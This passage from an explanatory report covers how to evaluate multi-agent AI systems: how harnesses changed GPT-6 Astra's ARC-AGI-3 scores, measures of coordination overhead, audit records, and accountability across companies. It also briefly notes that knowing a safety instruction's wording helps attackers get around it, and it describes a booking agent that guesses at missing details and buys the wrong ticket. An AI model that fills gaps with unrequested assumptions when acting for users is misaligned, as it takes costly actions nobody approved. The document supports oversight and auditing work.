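*Aligning AI Teams* provides the most direct evidence of a remedy for teams of language models. Teams most reliably returned to the behaviour of a single agent when a coordinating agent wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and another member, the safety lead, had the job of making sure that the others met them. The supervisors in the experiments by Erisken and colleagues had the task of producing agreement instead, which may be why they did little to steer the group. A safety lead can bring a team back to the standard of a single agent, so it helps only if the single agent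 was safe enough.

All these remedies are easiest to apply when one organization controls every component. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this as the simplest of three situations because the organization can test and restrict the whole system. Once agents from several organizations interact, no single organization can do this. A product such as Fugu is in between. Sakana AI controls the mediating layer and can filter what passes through it, but other companies build many of the workers and can change them.

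## What should an evaluation of a collective system record?

Sakana AI can change Fugu's mediating layer, and other companies can change its worker models, all under the same product name. A test score is therefore hard to use without an exact description of what the tester ran. The same model can score differently with a plain prompt, in a harness, or in the finished product with its filters, usage limits and fallback models.

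### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark's turn-based games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on the same games was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

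The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the earlier part of a long session, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

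| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

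The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This result makes the difference between the harnesses harder to explain, because if the model does no private reasoning at this setting, there is none to preserve, and most of the gain must come from something else in OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize reports no runs with only one of the two features, so their separate effects are unknown. Oddly, Astra in the Standard harness scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness does carry forward.

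OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that the harness can affect scores this much.

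Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the better figure for comparing it with another company's model, because both would get the same interface. The 99.9% is more useful to a developer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's context features. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

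Even a careful tester can report a figure without naming its harness alongside it. ARC Prize states in its summary that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but makes clear only further down that this result comes from the Provider Adapter.

Every worker in a collective system has a harness, so four workers with two possible harnesses each already give 16 versions of the system. Testers should leave filters on to find out what users can obtain, or turn them off to find out what could happen if the filters failed. The test report has to state whether the filters were on and whether a fallback model answered any of the questions.

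### Measuring what happens during a run

Two systems with the same score may do very different amounts of work. Kim and colleagues, who compared five architectures, measured this with coordination overhead and efficiency:

overhead = (T_group − T_single)/T_single × 100%,

efficiency = success rate / (T_group/T_single),

where T is the number of turns. Applied to their average success rates, these formulas give:

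| Architecture | Success rate | Overhead | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 285% | 0.12 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 0.07 |

An evaluation should state the unit in which it measures overhead. The orchestrated group was almost exactly as successful as the single agent but took nearly four times as many turns, an overhead of 285%. Kim and colleagues also describe overhead as the number of messages between agents, but their percentages can't measure that, because a single agent sends no messages and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

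Message density, another of their measures, is the number of messages per reasoning turn. Redundancy is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, which software calculates after converting each output into a list of numbers. High redundancy is hard to interpret without looking at the task. Two agents that summarize the same company filing have probably wasted effort, while two that independently reach the same total have provided a useful check. Outputs can also be similar because the agents all copied the same mistake.

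The time it takes to detect an error needs a clear starting point. In a test with planted errors, the natural measure is the number of steps from the error to the first component that rejects it. For a product in use, the measurement could start when a wrong answer first reaches a user. Average detection time covers only the errors that were detected, so if a system catches 60 of 100 planted errors after two steps on average, the tester should also report the 40 it missed.

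An evaluation should also test the people who supervise the system. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known bad outputs to those that human reviewers are asked to approve. Comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch given enough time shows how much the workload weakens their checks.

Counting wrong answers also treats all errors as equally serious. Maharaj and colleagues describe three kinds of error at Adobe. The worst is a wrong answer that looks right, which Adobe wants to keep below 5%. In the two milder kinds, the answer looks wrong, and they differ in whether rephrasing the question helps. Because reviewers may disagree about whether an answer "looks wrong", they answer a series of narrower questions, and a decision tree turns their replies into a severity level.

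Finally, a tester should run each task several times and keep every result, because the average alone can't show whether a vote or a second attempt would help. Suppose two systems each average 80% over five runs of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20. The second has an independent 80% chance of solving each task on each run, so it solves a given task in all five runs only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A vote or a second attempt could help the second system but not the first.

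### Coordination or parallel work?

Agents may adapt to each other without sending messages, and frequent messages don't necessarily mean that they are coordinating. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to look for coordination in what the agents do.

His test is a guessing game in which ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly. If the target is 57, for example, they can win only if some agents respond differently from the others, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

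For two agents i and j, Riedl divides the information that their current guesses give about their next pair of guesses into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S.

Here X stands for an agent's current guess and T for both agents' next guesses. Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the information that only one guess provides, R is redundancy, the information that either guess provides, and S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. If T were one bit that both agents already held, all the information would be redundant. If T were the exclusive-or of one random bit from each agent, all of it would be synergy.

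A second test looks at the whole group. Let V be the difference between the group's total and the target:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added together. The test can miss coordination if the agents are too similar. Suppose the group's current error gives 0.5 bits of information about the next one, and each of ten agents' guesses gives the same 0.1 bits. The sum counts this information ten times, so the score is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

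Such numbers can be positive by chance when the record is short, so Riedl compares each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. The other shifts the agents' sequences of guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the link between what different agents did in the same round. If the real game scores no higher than the shuffled ones, agents working in parallel could have produced the result.

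Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, 200 under each of three conditions. Some groups received only the rules, some also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and personality, and the rest had both personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Both tests found signs of synergy under all three conditions. But the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only in the groups with the added instruction, which suggests that the behaviour of those agents had become aligned with the shared goal. The agents in these groups also differed from each other most consistently.

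A developer couldn't use the whole-group test to decide whether one particular run was coordinated, because the evidence comes from combining the games. Only about 3.5% of individual games were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance alone.

Coordination didn't clearly improve results either, since the three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which recommends this kind of analysis, concludes from Riedl's results that performance improves only when both are present. That conclusion is too strong for a statistical association in one game, particularly as Riedl notes that synergy and redundancy often develop alongside success.

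Riedl doesn't claim that a group beats a single agent, and in this game one agent could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. The method also suits numbers better than text. To apply it to a team that writes reports, a tester would have to sort every message into a few categories and might lose the information that matters. For most products, a more practical test is to replace the real messages with irrelevant ones, as in the placebo debates described earlier.

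### Is there a general ability to work in groups?

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups of people who did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence or *c*, explained more than 40% of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

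Later researchers disagreed about whether there is a general factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and found little support for one. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found evidence for the factor.

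It is an open question whether groups of models have a similar general factor. Riedl's guessing game can't show whether they do, because such a factor can appear only when many groups do many different tasks. A test with models would also need to account for individual ability. A group of strong models would beat a group of weak ones at almost everything, which would produce a common factor even if working together added nothing. Researchers could take each group's score and subtract the score its best member gets alone on the same budget, then check whether groups with a large advantage on one task also have one on others.

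Kim and colleagues found that independent agents did better than an orchestrated group on command-line tasks but much worse on web research. This gives some reason to doubt that a single score for "teamwork" would help a developer much, since the best design may change with the task. The evidence is only indirect, because they compared designs rather than many different groups with the same design.

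### Hidden and changing components

A result is hard to reproduce if outsiders don't know which models produced it. Sakana AI treats Fugu's choice of models and the way it coordinates them as proprietary and doesn't show them to customers. When another company releases a new frontier model, Sakana AI also expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated Fugu models and then release them, so a customer who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different version of Fugu.

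Two customers may get different systems on the same day, because users of the basic Fugu can exclude particular models from the pool, for example to meet privacy rules. The pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed. Sakana AI publishes some useful details, including Fugu Ultra's version number and training cutoff date, and states that Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not in the pool. But in its demonstrations it calls the competing models A, B and C and reassigns the letters from one example to the next, so readers can't tell whether Fugu beat the same model twice.

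Even a fully disclosed test may be impossible to repeat if one of its models is no longer available. Kim and colleagues name all nine of their models, and with five architectures and six benchmarks they should have had 270 configurations. They had 260, because Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 3.7 before they ran the last two benchmarks. Anyone trying to repeat the earlier tests would now have the same problem. Open-weight models are easier to retest because testers can keep a copy.

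A company can at least compare versions of its own system. Maharaj and colleagues describe how Adobe updates its reserved set of test questions every quarter, which keeps the set stable long enough for fair comparisons but still reflects changes in what customers ask. When the questions change, the company should run one unchanged version of the system on both the old and the new set. If its score falls from 82% to 78%, the new questions are probably harder, and evaluators should not attribute that four-point drop to the next version.

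### What a usable record contains

These problems suggest what a tester should keep:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Component versions | Dated model names, the document index, the checker's code | Repeating the test after an update |
| Configuration | Prompts, reasoning effort, access lists, filters | Separating the effects of model and harness |
| Inputs and outputs of every step | The draft and instructions a checker received | Finding the cause of a failure |
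| Identity of each running copy | The second of two workers with the same model | Telling identical components apart |
| Routing | The model that answered each question, including fallbacks | Crediting the right model |
| Resources | Tokens, calls, time and money, including the search for a design | Comparing systems on an equal budget |
| Results of every run | Four successes and one failure on task 17 | Measuring reliability |

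Reid and colleagues would also record how each agent interpreted what it received. In their example, an employee asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Someone reading the message log would see that the airport was missing, but might not learn why the agent chose the city it did. A form with an empty "departure airport" field would make the gap visible before the booking.

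Some of this information may not be available to the tester. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system preserves Astra's private reasoning, but ARC Prize can't read it. Astra's highest score therefore has a less complete record of the information the model had at each step. Fuller traces make it easier to find the cause of a failure, so developers may have to choose between the best performance and the most complete record.

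Complete records also create a privacy risk, because they may copy customers' names, medical details or confidential documents into a log that could leak. Reid and colleagues describe a safeguard in which agents work with placeholders such as "customer ID", and separate software inserts the real values only where the recipient is allowed to see them. The log then holds the placeholders. This works for a date of birth but less well for a free-text complaint, because the agent may need to understand the private information itself.

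Prompts and routing rules can be trade secrets, and publishing them can help attackers, since someone who knows the exact wording of a safety instruction can design a request to get around it. A company could instead publish the versions, settings, costs and results, and let an auditor read the full traces under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but this is still better than a score from an unknown set of models.

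### Responsibility across companies

If several companies supply the components, the record must also serve a legal purpose. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system built on it. The model's provider must document the model's training and testing, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, though the provider may protect its trade secrets. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

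The system's provider has its heaviest duties if the system is for a high-risk use, such as choosing job applicants. Once these rules apply, the provider will have to manage risks, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. It will also need written agreements with its component suppliers specifying the information and technical access they must provide. These duties concern the whole system, so good test results for each model won't be enough to meet them.

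Outside high-risk uses, the Act requires much less of the system's provider. A general assistant could combine models from four companies, each with its own documentation, without anyone having to test the combination as they would for a high-risk use. A trained orchestrator is itself a language model, so its maker could have a model provider's duties too. Sakana AI doesn't offer Fugu in the EU while it works on complying with data-protection law and other EU rules.

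In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors examine either a model or a finished application and miss what happens between them. They call the combined effects of interacting components a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report.

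An auditor who tested only the language model might find its reply suitable for a crisis, while one who tested only the chatbot would see an overreaction but not know where it began. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow the data from component to component, record how each one changes it, and test different configurations. They also want auditors to find out who controls each component, because the company that notices a problem may not be able to fix it. Which components an auditor can list depends on their access. What looks from outside like a single content filter may consist of a model, several rules and a queue for human review.

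The proposal is a research programme and includes no experiment showing that such audits find more problems. Planting errors and tracing their effects, as in the experiments described earlier, would be one way to carry it out. But auditing every possible path would quickly become impossible, especially if agents choose their tools while they work.

The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 is more specific about systems that span several companies. Each company may keep good logs, but an investigator can't reconstruct a failure if the logs can't be matched with one another. Reid and colleagues therefore call for shared identities for agents, a common log that reveals any later alteration, and a digital signature from each company on the record of its own agents' actions. The signature prevents a company from later presenting a different version of the record, though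 it doesn't prove that the record is true.

Reid and colleagues also want companies to test their agents together in a shared environment. A company that can't arrange this could build stand-ins for the other companies' agents, but the results would depend on its guesses about how those agents behave.

Some failures will be hard to assign even with perfect records, because each component's output was reasonable and the harm came from the combination. The framework recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for these failures. For instance, a contract could make the company that runs the orchestrator answerable for every final answer, and leave it to recover the cost from a supplier whose worker model made the mistake.
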